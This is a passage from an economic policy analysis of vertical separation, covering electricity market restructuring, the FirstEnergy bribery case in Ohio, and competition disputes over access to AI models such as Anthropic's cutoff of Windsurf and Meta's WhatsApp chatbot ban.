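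Britain still had a reason to make its grid operator independent after separating ownership of power plants from the grid. National Grid no longer had power plants in Britain to favor, but it owned the high-voltage lines in England and Wales and advised the government on how many more to build. In October 2024 the government moved planning and daily operation to a new public company, the National Energy System Operator.

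The cloud equivalent of an independent grid operator would be an outside body that decides who gets scarce AI chips while Amazon or Google still owns them. Its job would be harder than the grid operator's because developers write their software for particular chips, whereas a megawatt-hour is the same from any plant.

### Why prices can rise when costs fall

A regulated utility charges roughly its average cost, while an independent generator charges the highest price it can get. Customers therefore benefit from separation only if it cuts costs by more than the generator's new margin.

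MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, express this with a standard formula. If c is the cost of producing another unit and ε is the elasticity of demand, a profit-maximizing seller charges

w = c / (1 + 1/ε).

Suppose ε is −5, so a seller loses about 5% of its sales when it raises its price by 1%. The price is then 1.25 times the cost. If a regulated plant produced power for $40 and competition cuts that cost to $38, the wholesale price rises to $47.50. Costs would have to fall by 20% to bring the price back to $40. The 5% savings that Cicala and others found would be enough only if ε were −20 or lower, which requires very strong competition.

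Prices can also rise without any market power. Suppose half of a utility's power comes from plants that cost $20 to run and half from plants that cost $50. Leaving aside the cost of building the plants, a regulated customer pays the average, $35. In a competitive market, the $50 plants set the price for all the power, so the customer pays $50. If higher gas prices add $20 to the cost of running the expensive plants, the market price rises by $20 and the regulated price by only $10.

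To see which effect was larger, MacKay and Mercadal studied 78 private utilities in 17 states that restructured. They matched each with the three utilities in states that had not restructured that were most similar in size, fuel costs and types of plant in 1994. The table shows how much more each figure changed from its 1999 level in the restructured states than in the comparison group.

| Change per megawatt-hour | 2000–2005 | 2006–2011 | 2012–2016 |
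|---|---|---|---|
| Retail price | +$3.91 | +$12.60 | +$6.98 |
| Wholesale price | −$1.82 | +$4.66 | +$8.45 |
| Fuel cost of the most expensive plants | −$0.62 | −$10.19 | −$10.55 |
| Wholesale margin over that cost | −$1.59 | +$13.23 | +$17.26 |

Over the whole period, retail prices rose by almost $8 more than in the comparison group, from a starting price of $78. MacKay and Mercadal attribute most of the increase to market power among generators. Utilities often sold all their plants to a single buyer, so concentration stayed high. The average concentration index among companies selling power to utilities remained above 3,000, equivalent to about three equal-sized firms. Margins rose more in states with more concentrated generation, as expected from the theory, but the correlation was only 0.36 across 16 states and could easily be due to chance.

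They measured costs at the most expensive quarter of production to avoid mistaking the ordinary profits of cheap plants for market power. The measure is imperfect, since in 1999 it was about $5 higher than the wholesale price. Borenstein and Bushnell had earlier argued that gas prices explained most of the difference between the two groups of states. The retail gap shrank when gas became cheap after 2008, which partly fits this explanation, but the wholesale gap kept growing, which does not.

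California also has a large influence on the average. *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, reports Bushnell's observation that without California, the increases in restructured states look much like those elsewhere. MacKay and Mercadal's state estimates partly support this. Weighted by electricity sold, they average an increase of about 6%, or 3.6% without California. The estimates range from a 21% increase in California to a 12% decrease in Illinois.

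The estimates also use the local utility's price, although many businesses had switched to competing retailers. Accounting for those retailers reduces the estimated loss to customers from $8.7 billion to $5.5 billion a year. The price increase is therefore less certain than the cost savings. But after two decades, there is little evidence of the general price cut that supporters of restructuring promised.

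### Separation on paper

Utilities in Illinois postponed the effects of a separation law for years. They generated more than 80% of their power themselves before the reform and only about 10% by 2001. But most of the plants had gone to companies with the same parent, and these companies sold the power back to the utilities under long contracts. Purchases from affiliated companies did not fall until those contracts ended in 2006. Wholesale prices then jumped, as did retail prices, which the state had frozen for households and small businesses.

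In the restructured states, the share of customers' power that utilities supplied from their own plants had fallen by 44 percentage points by 2002, relative to the comparison group. If affiliated companies are counted as part of the utility, the drop did not pass 40 points until 2010.

MacKay and Mercadal treat the contracts as a way around the law, but the contracts also seem to have kept prices down, because the large increases came as they expired. California's crisis suggests that the timing was not a coincidence, since a generator that has sold its power in advance gains little from a high spot price. A legislature that wants independent suppliers may have to accept some long-term contracts between them and their former owners, at least until there are enough competitors to keep prices down.

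### Europe's compromise

In 2007 the European Commission proposed that companies with power plants either sell their high-voltage grids or hand control of them to an independent operator. France, Germany and six other countries objected, and the energy package the EU adopted in 2009 gave governments three options.

| Option | Who owns the grid | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership unbundling | A company that controls no generator or retailer | The same company |
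| Independent system operator | The integrated company | An outside operator, which also plans investment |
| Independent transmission operator | The integrated company | Its own subsidiary, under strict rules |

An independent transmission operator resembles Openreach after 2017. It has its own staff and a compliance officer, and its managers may not move freely to and from the parent company. The national regulator reviews its ten-year investment plan every year and can make it build what the plan requires, or let someone else build it. Governments could choose this model or the outside operator only for grids that integrated companies already owned in 2009. France used this model to keep its grid under EDF, the dominant generator.

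E.ON, one of Germany's largest power companies, sold its grid in 2010 to TenneT, a company owned by the Dutch state. E.ON had promised the sale to end a European Commission investigation into whether it favored its own plants when buying power to balance the grid. TenneT had no plants to favor, but by late 2011 it was warning the German government that it lacked the money to connect offshore wind farms on time. It found a lasting source of money only in 2025, when it arranged to sell up to 46% of the German grid to outside investors for as much as €9.5 billion.

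An OECD working paper, *Has Deregulation Increased Investment in Infrastructure?*, gives some reason to worry that separation reduces investment. It examined companies' investment between 1980 and 2006 and found that in Europe, more vertical integration went with higher investment in electricity. A company that owns both plants and wires can plan them together and use profits from one to finance the other.

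But the data cover whole companies, so higher investment might mean more power plants instead of more grid. More investment is also not always better, as England's early gas plants showed, and a utility with a guaranteed return may build too much. The data end before the 2009 package, so they cannot show whether any of its three options did better. Retail prices do not help much either, because transmission is a small part of the bill and changes in fuel costs and taxes easily hide any effect.

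### Power for data centers

U.S. electricity demand hardly grew in the decade after 2007. Data centers have made it grow again, which tests whether independent companies will build plants when no regulator orders them to.

PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the following year. For a customer with constant demand, that is a rise from about $1 to $11 per megawatt-hour. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion bill to data centers, most of them not yet built. The next two auctions reached a price cap of around $330, and the December 2025 auction still secured 6.6 gigawatts less than PJM's reliability target.

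This is a poor result for a market in which high prices are supposed to lead to new plants, but separation is only one possible cause. PJM includes integrated utilities as well as separated ones. Its largest cluster of data centers is in Northern Virginia, where the utility, Dominion, owns power plants and earns a regulated return on them. PJM also stopped accepting new applications to connect plants in 2022 while it worked through a backlog, so for several years the independent operator itself held up new plants. Texas, which separated its utilities more thoroughly, connects plants faster and has rapidly added solar power and batteries.

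Integrated utilities can commit to new plants sooner because their customers guarantee the cost. In December 2025 Georgia's regulators let Georgia Power add almost 10 gigawatts, mostly for data centers. If the data centers don't come, other customers may have to pay for much of the new capacity. In a separated market, the generator's shareholders would bear that loss, which is one reason generators hesitate to build.

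Some utilities in states that separated generation from the grid now want to own power plants again. Pennsylvania legislators introduced bills in 2025 to allow this, with support from PPL, one of the state's largest utilities. Independent generators object that a utility with guaranteed revenue would drive them out of the market. A utility that owned plants would also regain a motive to delay competitors' connections to its local wires, and would have more to gain from influencing the officials who set its rates.

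Long contracts could pay for new plants without putting them back under the utilities. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold a special auction for 15-year contracts with new power plants, and to charge the cost to data centers that had not arranged their own supply. Those contracts would give builders much of the certainty that a regulated utility has, and the companies creating the demand would carry more of the risk.

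## Bribery and electricity regulation in Ohio

Ohio separated its power plants from its local wires in the 2000s but let the same parent companies own both. In 2021 one of those parents, FirstEnergy, admitted bribing the speaker of the Ohio House and the state's top utility regulator. This was an extreme case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it should control. The case is unusually well documented because the settlement quotes the executives' text messages.

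### Separate companies, one parent

A 1999 law let Ohioans choose their electricity retailer starting in 2001, while the local wires remained a regulated monopoly. The law required each utility to put competitive businesses, such as power plants, into separate companies, and barred it from favoring those companies or charging their costs to its own customers.

FirstEnergy owns three Ohio utilities. By the end of 2005 they had transferred their plants to sister companies, and a subsidiary called FirstEnergy Solutions sold the power. Customers had meanwhile paid billions of dollars in transition charges for plants that competition might make unprofitable, and after that shareholders bore the risk of losses.

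Shale gas then made electricity cheap, and FirstEnergy's coal and nuclear plants could not compete. In late 2016 the company reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. A traditional utility could have kept charging its customers for the reactors, but FirstEnergy had given up that protection and wanted it back.

FirstEnergy first sought help by lawful means. In 2016 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) let FirstEnergy's utilities buy power from their sister companies, with customers bearing the risk, but federal regulators intervened. The commission then approved a new charge, officially to modernize the grid, but did not require FirstEnergy to spend the money on the grid. The Ohio Supreme Court struck down the charge in 2019, but customers did not get back the more than $400 million they had already paid. Three bills to support FirstEnergy's nuclear plants failed in 2017,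 and the federal government also did not provide the help the company wanted. FirstEnergy Solutions filed for bankruptcy in March 2018.

### The speaker's nonprofit

Larry Householder, a Republican, returned to the Ohio House in January 2017 and wanted to become its speaker. That month, he and his strategist had two dinners in Washington with FirstEnergy's chief executive, Chuck Jones, and a senior vice president, Michael Dowling. Dowling advised them to set up a type of nonprofit that can take unlimited donations without naming its donors, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Householder* (Sixth Circuit, 2025). They called it Generation Now, and FirstEnergy pledged it $1 million.

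Householder used the money to recruit and support candidates who would vote for him as speaker. In October 2018 a lobbyist for FirstEnergy Solutions handed him a $400,000 check during a meeting about the company's problems. He became speaker three months later. FirstEnergy executives then edited paper drafts of the bailout bill, and a lobbyist carried the drafts to and from Householder's office about a dozen times to avoid leaving a record.

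The governor signed the result, House Bill 6, in July 2019. It had passed its final House vote by 51 to 38, one vote more than it needed.

| Part of the law | Who gained | Who would pay | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million a year for two nuclear plants, 2021–2027 | FirstEnergy Solutions and its later owners | All Ohio electricity customers, up to 85 cents a month per household | A court blocked the charge and legislators repealed it in 2021 |
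| Revenue fixed at the level of 2018, a year of high sales | FirstEnergy's three utilities | Those utilities' customers | Ended in 2021 |
| Subsidies for two coal plants from the 1950s | Other Ohio utilities that owned shares in them | All customers, up to $1.50 a month per household | Ended in 2025 |

Opponents tried to force a referendum but did not collect enough signatures. They had 90 days to collect about 265,000, but a dispute over the petition's wording left them only 54 days. FirstEnergy and its affiliates sent Generation Now about $38 million between August and October, and people working against the petition harassed and assaulted its signature collectors. A lobbyist, Matt Borges, paid $15,000 to an employee of the signature firm for inside information, but the employee had already gone to the FBI.

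FirstEnergy and FirstEnergy Solutions paid Generation Now a total of almost $60 million, according to the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, 2021). About $43 million came from FirstEnergy Solutions, most of it while that company was bankrupt.

### The regulator's consulting fee

Sam Randazzo was a lawyer for large industrial electricity users and also a paid consultant to FirstEnergy, whose interests often conflicted with theirs. In 2015 FirstEnergy agreed to pay him more, and in exchange his industrial clients dropped their opposition to one of its rate plans.

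On January 2, 2019, FirstEnergy paid Randazzo's firm $4,333,333 for the remaining six years of the consulting agreement, although the company had no legal duty to pay it then. A month later, the governor chose Randazzo to chair the utility commission. FirstEnergy admitted that it had paid him to use the office for its benefit.

The company expected a rate review due in 2024 to reduce its revenue. The commission canceled the requirement for the review in November 2019. The next day an executive sent Randazzo a picture of FirstEnergy's rising share price with a thank-you note. The same executive wrote that by March 2020 people at the commission were asking "does he work there or for us?"

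### Convictions and penalties

Householder is serving a 20-year prison sentence, and Borges was sentenced to five years. AP (2026) reported that the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear their appeals in April 2026 and that Householder's lawyer said he would again seek a presidential pardon. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died in 2024 before trial.

Jones and Dowling deny wrongdoing. Their state trial ended without a verdict in March 2026. The state's attorney general told News From The States that ten of the 12 jurors had thought them guilty. In June, a grand jury indicted them again on a combined 22 felony counts (WYSU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026)). In July, the new attorney general expected a retrial that fall, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026).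 They also face federal charges.

FirstEnergy avoided a federal conviction by admitting the facts, cooperating and paying $230 million. It later paid $20 million to settle with the state and $100 million to the federal securities regulator. In January 2026 the utility commission approved a settlement that returns about $280 million to customers. In *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*, Kowalski puts the law's cost to customers at about half a billion dollars, even without the nuclear charge.

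These penalties may be too small to deter a company that thinks it can avoid detection. The appeals court valued the bailout at $1.3 billion. If FirstEnergy and its generating business are treated as one company, an undetected scheme would have gained it about $1.24 billion after the $60 million in payments. If it were caught before collecting anything, it would lose those payments and about $630 million in penalties and refunds, for a total of about $690 million. The scheme would be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 64%. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but as of April 2026 only Householder and Borges had served time.

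### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries obtain favorable regulation by giving politicians votes and money. An industry with a lot at stake has good reason to organize, while each of its customers usually loses too little to make organizing worthwhile. Later economists, including Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, added that a regulator depends on the industry for information about costs, so the industry gains if the regulator overlooks or hides what it knows.

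The nuclear charge fits the theory closely. At 85 cents a month for seven years, it would have cost a household at most $71.40, too little to justify an afternoon of collecting signatures, while the plants' owners would have received $1.05 billion. Stigler also expected industries to seek laws that weaken substitutes for their products. House Bill 6 cut the state's renewable energy target and ended its energy efficiency programs, both of which had reduced demand for power from existing plants.

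But concentrated interests do not always get what they want. Owners of gas-fired plants also had a lot at stake and opposed subsidies for competing reactors. FirstEnergy's ordinary lobbying had failed in 2017, and even after the company spent millions of dollars, the speaker was still looking for one more vote.

Lack of information explains less of this case, although legislators relied on FirstEnergy to draft the bill. An executive wrote in a text message that the commission's staff wanted to change how the company would collect its guaranteed revenue. The commissioners still approved the company's filing 5–0. Better data would not have helped much, because the chair had taken the company's money.

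### Arizona's integrated utility

Arizona Public Service owns power plants and wires and sells electricity to the public. It planned to move its plants into a separate company, but state regulators stopped the transfer in 2002, after California's electricity crisis.

Arizonans elect the commission that regulates their utilities. In 2014, groups that did not name their donors spent heavily to help two candidates, who both won. One Arizona utility refused for years to say whether it had funded this spending. In 2019, under subpoena, it disclosed that its parent company had given more than $10 million to political groups around that election. The parent also spent about $4 million openly on the 2016 race, and the next year the commission allowed the utility to collect about $95 million a year more from customers. Nobody has shown that a commissioner promised anything in return, and prosecutors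 did not charge the company. A commission with different members cut the utility's rates in 2021.

The Arizona case shows that a utility can seek influence over its regulators without being separated, and the Ohio case shows that separation does not prevent this, at least when the companies keep a common parent. Full ownership separation would probably not have removed the motive in Ohio. FirstEnergy Solutions would still have wanted a subsidy under another owner, and the wires companies would still have wanted guaranteed revenue and no rate review. Two cases cannot show whether separation makes capture more or less common on average.

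Ownership separation would have prevented a different abuse. A 2021 audit found that FirstEnergy had not kept its regulated and unregulated businesses properly apart, according to *OCC's Five-Year Fight Pays Off*, from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents households in utility cases. The 2026 settlement includes $5 million for a group of competing retailers over these violations, News 5 Cleveland reported. An AI law that separated cloud and models but let them keep the same parent company would need similar audits.

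### Where bribery begins

Householder argued that the payments were campaign contributions, which the First Amendment protects. The Sixth Circuit agreed that a contribution is a bribe only if the official accepts it in return for a promise of specific official action, not just because the donor hopes to influence the official. The promise can be unwritten, and a jury can infer it from what both sides said and did.

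Suppose a candidate has always supported nuclear subsidies, and a power company gives her $1 million because it wants her to win. The donation is legal. If she promises to introduce a subsidy bill in exchange for the money, the deal is a crime, even though the public sees the same donation and the same bill in both cases.

Bribery law therefore does not cover most regulatory capture. A company can lobby legislators, contest every unfavorable decision until opponents run out of money, or hire former regulators for what they know. Some of this is useful, because a regulator needs to hear how a rule would affect the network, and a company should be able to challenge a bad decision. But customers can rarely afford to do the same.

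### Safeguards

The case for disclosure is the strongest. FirstEnergy stated publicly that its effort "would not have been possible" without a nonprofit that could hide its donors. Prosecutors required that statement, so it deserves some caution, but the text messages also show how much the executives valued secrecy. The settlement required FirstEnergy to publish its payments to such groups for three years. In 2022 Arizona's voters adopted a broader rule requiring groups that spend heavily on campaigns to name the original source of large donations.

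Disclosure only helps if someone acts on it. Days before the governor chose Randazzo, a bankruptcy filing revealed that his firm had received money from FirstEnergy Solutions. The executives thought his candidacy was over, but the council that screens candidates gave him more votes than anyone else. "That bullet grazed the temple," one executive wrote. A rule barring anyone a utility had recently paid would have excluded him regardless of the council's views.

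Independent funding has less evidence behind it. The Consumers' Counsel opposed House Bill 6 before it passed and pursued refunds for six years, which few households could have done themselves. Its money comes from a charge on utilities, so it does not depend on donations, but legislators set its budget and cut it sharply in 2011. Arizona offered public campaign money to candidates for its utility commission, but outside groups still outspent them. The regulator's information should be independent too. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, Ohio's commission used to show utilities drafts of "independent" audit reports before releasing them, but has now changed this practice.

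Simple rules help by giving a captured regulator less to decide. Randazzo's commission could cancel FirstEnergy's 2024 rate review with a single order. A state law passed in 2025 now requires rate reviews every three years, so canceling them would take a public vote in the legislature. But simple rules don't protect against a captured legislature, which can write simple rules of its own, such as the fixed charge of 85 cents a month.

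## Access to AI models

AI companies have begun to cut off customers that compete with them or seem about to. In the United States they are usually free to do so, because no statute requires a developer to sell access to its models. Competition law in Europe is stricter, and regulators there have ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf, an American startup, made a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on a user's instructions. The agent used other companies' models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. By April 2025, Windsurf had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported that the two companies had agreed on the deal.

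Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end direct access to its Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf had already been left without direct access to Claude 4 at its launch, while other coding tools, including Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, seemed to have it from the first day.

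Anthropic said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly at a conference that week that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which Anthropic expected new Amazon infrastructure to relieve, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access rather than another customer's.

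Anthropic may also have wanted to protect its own coding agent, Claude Code, which it had launched that February. But it kept supplying Cursor, which also competed with Claude Code. Windsurf regained access to Claude after the OpenAI deal collapsed, and by January 2026 its default model was based on Claude. Both facts suggest that Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid helping OpenAI.

Windsurf let customers use Claude through their own Anthropic accounts and offered a discount on Google's Gemini, but some users still left. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf never closed, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* notes that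 licensing and hiring deals like Google's avoid the risk that regulators will delay or block an acquisition. A separation law that covered only company ownership would not apply to these deals either.

Claude was not obviously a bottleneck, since Windsurf could still offer Gemini and OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Those shares give a concentration index of more than 2,800, far above Akimitsu's traffic-based figure of 1,150. The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, but spending is probably a better measure than traffic of how much application companies depend on a model developer.

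The leader has also changed quickly. OpenAI had half of the market at the end of 2023. Ramzanali and Rajan respond that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting harm, because even a few months in the lead can give a developer time to weaken the companies built on its model. This argument is convincing for startups, which may run out of money before another developer takes the lead.

### A neutrality rule for models

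Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a law that would require developers to treat similar customers alike. The draft comes from the same Vanderbilt policy center as the blueprint for separating the cloud. The table shows how the draft's main clauses would apply to Windsurf.

| What the draft requires | How it applies to Windsurf |
|---|---|
| No unjust or unreasonable discrimination among "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed or model versions | Protects Windsurf if it was in a similar position to Cursor and the other tools that kept access |
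| The same treatment for customers the developer owns, invests in or works with | Bars favoring an affiliate, but Claude Code may not count as a customer because Anthropic runs it in-house |
| No favoring of affiliates when computing is scarce | Stops Anthropic from moving Windsurf's capacity to an affiliate, but not to an unrelated customer |
| No use of an application's confidential business information to compete with it | Matters only if Anthropic used Windsurf's information for Claude Code |
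| Public prices, discounts and policies on refusing service | Might have warned Windsurf that a new owner could cost it access |

The draft does not define "similarly situated", and the Windsurf dispute depends on what that term means. If the test is what a customer buys and how it uses the model, Windsurf closely resembled Cursor. If the customer's owner also counts, Anthropic could say that a company about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to its other customers. The rule would then fail to protect any customer bought by the model provider's competitor, which is when the customer is most likely to need protection.

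Ramzanali and Rajan modeled this clause on the Communications Act of 1934, which compares services instead of customers. Courts applying that law ask whether two services are alike and whether their terms differ, and then make the telephone company justify any difference. The draft compares customers, which makes it easier for a developer to cite ownership as a difference between them.

They conclude that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off. That is plausible, because Anthropic had supplied other customers with links to OpenAI. Copilot belonged to Microsoft, then OpenAI's main backer, and OpenAI's startup fund had led an early investment in Cursor. Anthropic also acted on reports of a purchase by OpenAI that had not happened. But a court could decide otherwise, so the law should require courts to ignore who owns a customer unless the developer can show a specific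 risk.

The draft's exceptions also need work. Developers could refuse to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that are on federal sanctions or security lists. Another exception is apparently meant to cover fraud and misuse, but it provides only that nothing in the law requires a developer to "protect against" such activity. Read literally, this excuses developers from policing misuse but gives them no right to turn away customers they suspect. It should instead let developers refuse service to prevent misuse.

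Unlike an access mandate, a neutrality rule might allow a developer to use its best model only in its own products and sell it to nobody. The draft could therefore defeat its own purpose by encouraging developers to close their APIs, unless the law clearly treats in-house products as customers. Even then, a developer could argue that an outside company is not in a similar position to its own staff.

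Two other clauses could cost customers money. The ban on bundling a model with products it does not require might stop Anthropic from selling a single subscription that includes both Claude and Claude Code. Making every discount public would let a few large developers easily see when one of them cuts its price, which makes a price cut less attractive. After Denmark's competition authority began publishing the actual prices of ready-mixed concrete in 1993, prices rose 15% to 20% within about a year. Giving the contracts to a regulator in confidence would let it detect discrimination without helping competitors coordinate.

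### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In the WhatsApp dispute, Meta controlled access to an application it owns rather than to a model. Businesses use an API to exchange messages with customers on WhatsApp, and OpenAI and other developers had used it to offer their assistants there. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned these assistants, but it kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp. The terms took full effect on January 15, 2026.

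Italy's competition authority was already investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position by giving Meta AI greater prominence in WhatsApp. In November it added WhatsApp's new terms barring rival AI chatbots to the case, and on December 24 it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025), waiting for a final decision might have allowed serious and irreparable harm. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said that chatbots had strained systems not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

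The European Commission opened its own case in December. *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (Hancock) reports that Meta let competing assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee in March 2026 and offered them a free month in May. Neither offer satisfied the Commission, which considered the fee equivalent to a ban. On June 9 it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before October 15. This was only the Commission's second interim order under the current rules, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). A breach could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

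*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta's main objection was that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. The complaint about price is fair, since handling messages costs something and zero is probably too low. But the Commission could restore a previous price in a few weeks, whereas setting a cost-based one would have led to the kind of dispute that American telephone companies had over rents. The risk to investment also seems modest, since Meta had chosen to offer these terms itself.

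The law behind the order matters more for AI than the order itself. European courts used to require proof that rivals could not do without the dominant company's input. In the Android Auto case of February 2025, the EU's highest court dropped that requirement for platforms that their owners built for others to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* argued, before either order, that WhatsApp's business service fits this description. Meta might have won under the older test, because ChatGPT could clearly survive without WhatsApp.

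Developers also build model APIs for other companies to use, so a developer that became dominant in Europe could face the same duty. Its dominance would be harder to prove than WhatsApp's was, because several developers sell comparable models. Since *Trinko*, a competitor refused access has much less legal recourse in the United States.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order. The Commission published its full decision in October. It had rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban, and that the fee restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Ribera (2026), the EU's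 competition commissioner, hoped to finish the investigation before June 2029.

Italy took ten weeks to act and the Commission almost eight months. Both were fast for competition authorities, but Windsurf had a new owner about six weeks after losing Claude, so even an interim order at Italy's speed would have come too late. A rule requiring several months' notice before a cutoff would have helped Windsurf more, and a court could enforce it without ruling on dominance.

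### Google keeps Chrome and its ad exchange

American courts have been reluctant to order breakups in the two large cases against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025, reasoning that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions.

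Mehta ordered conduct rules and data sharing instead. Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, but it may still pay to be the default. It must give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on how people use the results. It must also sell them search results and search advertising for up to five years, so they can serve customers while building their own systems. This follows the ladder of investment approach, and Mehta tried to avoid its main weakness by limiting how much a competitor may rely on Google's results.

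AI affected the ruling in opposite ways. Mehta thought that well-funded AI developers had a better chance of competing with Google than any traditional search company had in decades, which made drastic measures seem less necessary. But he also extended the contract rules to Gemini, which had played no part in the original violation, to stop Google from winning the market for AI assistants the same way it had protected its position in search. Chatbot developers can also apply for the search data.

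The success of the rules will depend partly on money. If Google and a chatbot developer both bid for a place on a phone, Google can usually pay more, and the phone maker may see little reason to take a second product. The shared data should be more useful, because a new search engine cannot buy years of data on users' clicks elsewhere. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

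The advertising case was closer to the problem of vertical integration in AI. Google runs an exchange where publishers auction advertising space and supplies the software they use to sell it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell the exchange, while Google offered to give competing publisher software the same live bids as its own. Brinkema also declined to order a breakup. At closing arguments she had worried that appeals could delay a sale for years, while conduct rules could take effect sooner.

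That reasoning would also apply to an AI company. A judge can consider a breakup only after finding a violation, and by then the market may have changed enough to make a milder remedy look sufficient. The government sued Google over search in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. So supporters of separating cloud and models will probably need a new law.

### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

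Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face and pledged to keep it neutral between hardware makers. Hugging Face runs the most widely used website for sharing open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also maintains free software for running them on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and others. That software makes it easier for customers to switch from Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has a reason to let support for competing chips decline.

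Merger regulators could turn the pledge into a binding condition of the purchase. Nvidia's past deals suggest that they should make the condition specific. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, a British processor designer, it promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block the deal anyway, partly because Arm's customers competed with Nvidia, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

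China approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and keep its products compatible with competitors' equipment. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated competition law in connection with the deal. By then American export controls restricted what Nvidia could sell in China, and the two governments were negotiating over trade, so it is hard to tell how much the finding had to do with Nvidia's conduct. Still, the case shows that a regulator can seek to enforce merger conditions years after a deal.

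Without such a condition, the pledge would be much weaker. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception, but "neutral" is vague enough for Nvidia to dispute almost any accusation. Users have some protection because Hugging Face's main software library has an open license, so AMD or Amazon could copy it and continue the work. The website would be harder to replace, because developers publish their models where other developers already look for them.

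If Hugging Face favored Nvidia, it would probably do so by making other chipmakers wait. It could support every chip and still release its fastest code for Nvidia's chips first, or assign its best engineers to them. A promise based on equivalence of inputs, the British rule for Openreach, would be more useful than a promise to support every chip. Hugging Face would give every chipmaker the same technical information on the same day and the same route for submitting improvements, and an outside monitor could check the dates. Nvidia could still write better software for its own chips, provided its engineers used that route too.

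### Safety and commercial refusals

Safety is the most serious objection to a duty to supply AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general sale because the model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It gave access to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. A rule requiring Anthropic to serve all customers would have helped attackers as much as defenders.

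But the selection was also commercially valuable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all own shares in Anthropic, were among the first partners. Much of the world runs on their software, so they were sensible choices. Still, a small security company without access might reasonably ask why its larger competitors got a better model months earlier. The Vanderbilt draft covers discrimination in "version availability", and because its misuse exception is faulty, Anthropic would have to argue that the selection was reasonable.

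OpenAI's dispute with Cursor is harder to classify. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed November 12 as the shutoff date, and withheld its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, citing a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also mentions a new level of accountability for how customers use Astra.

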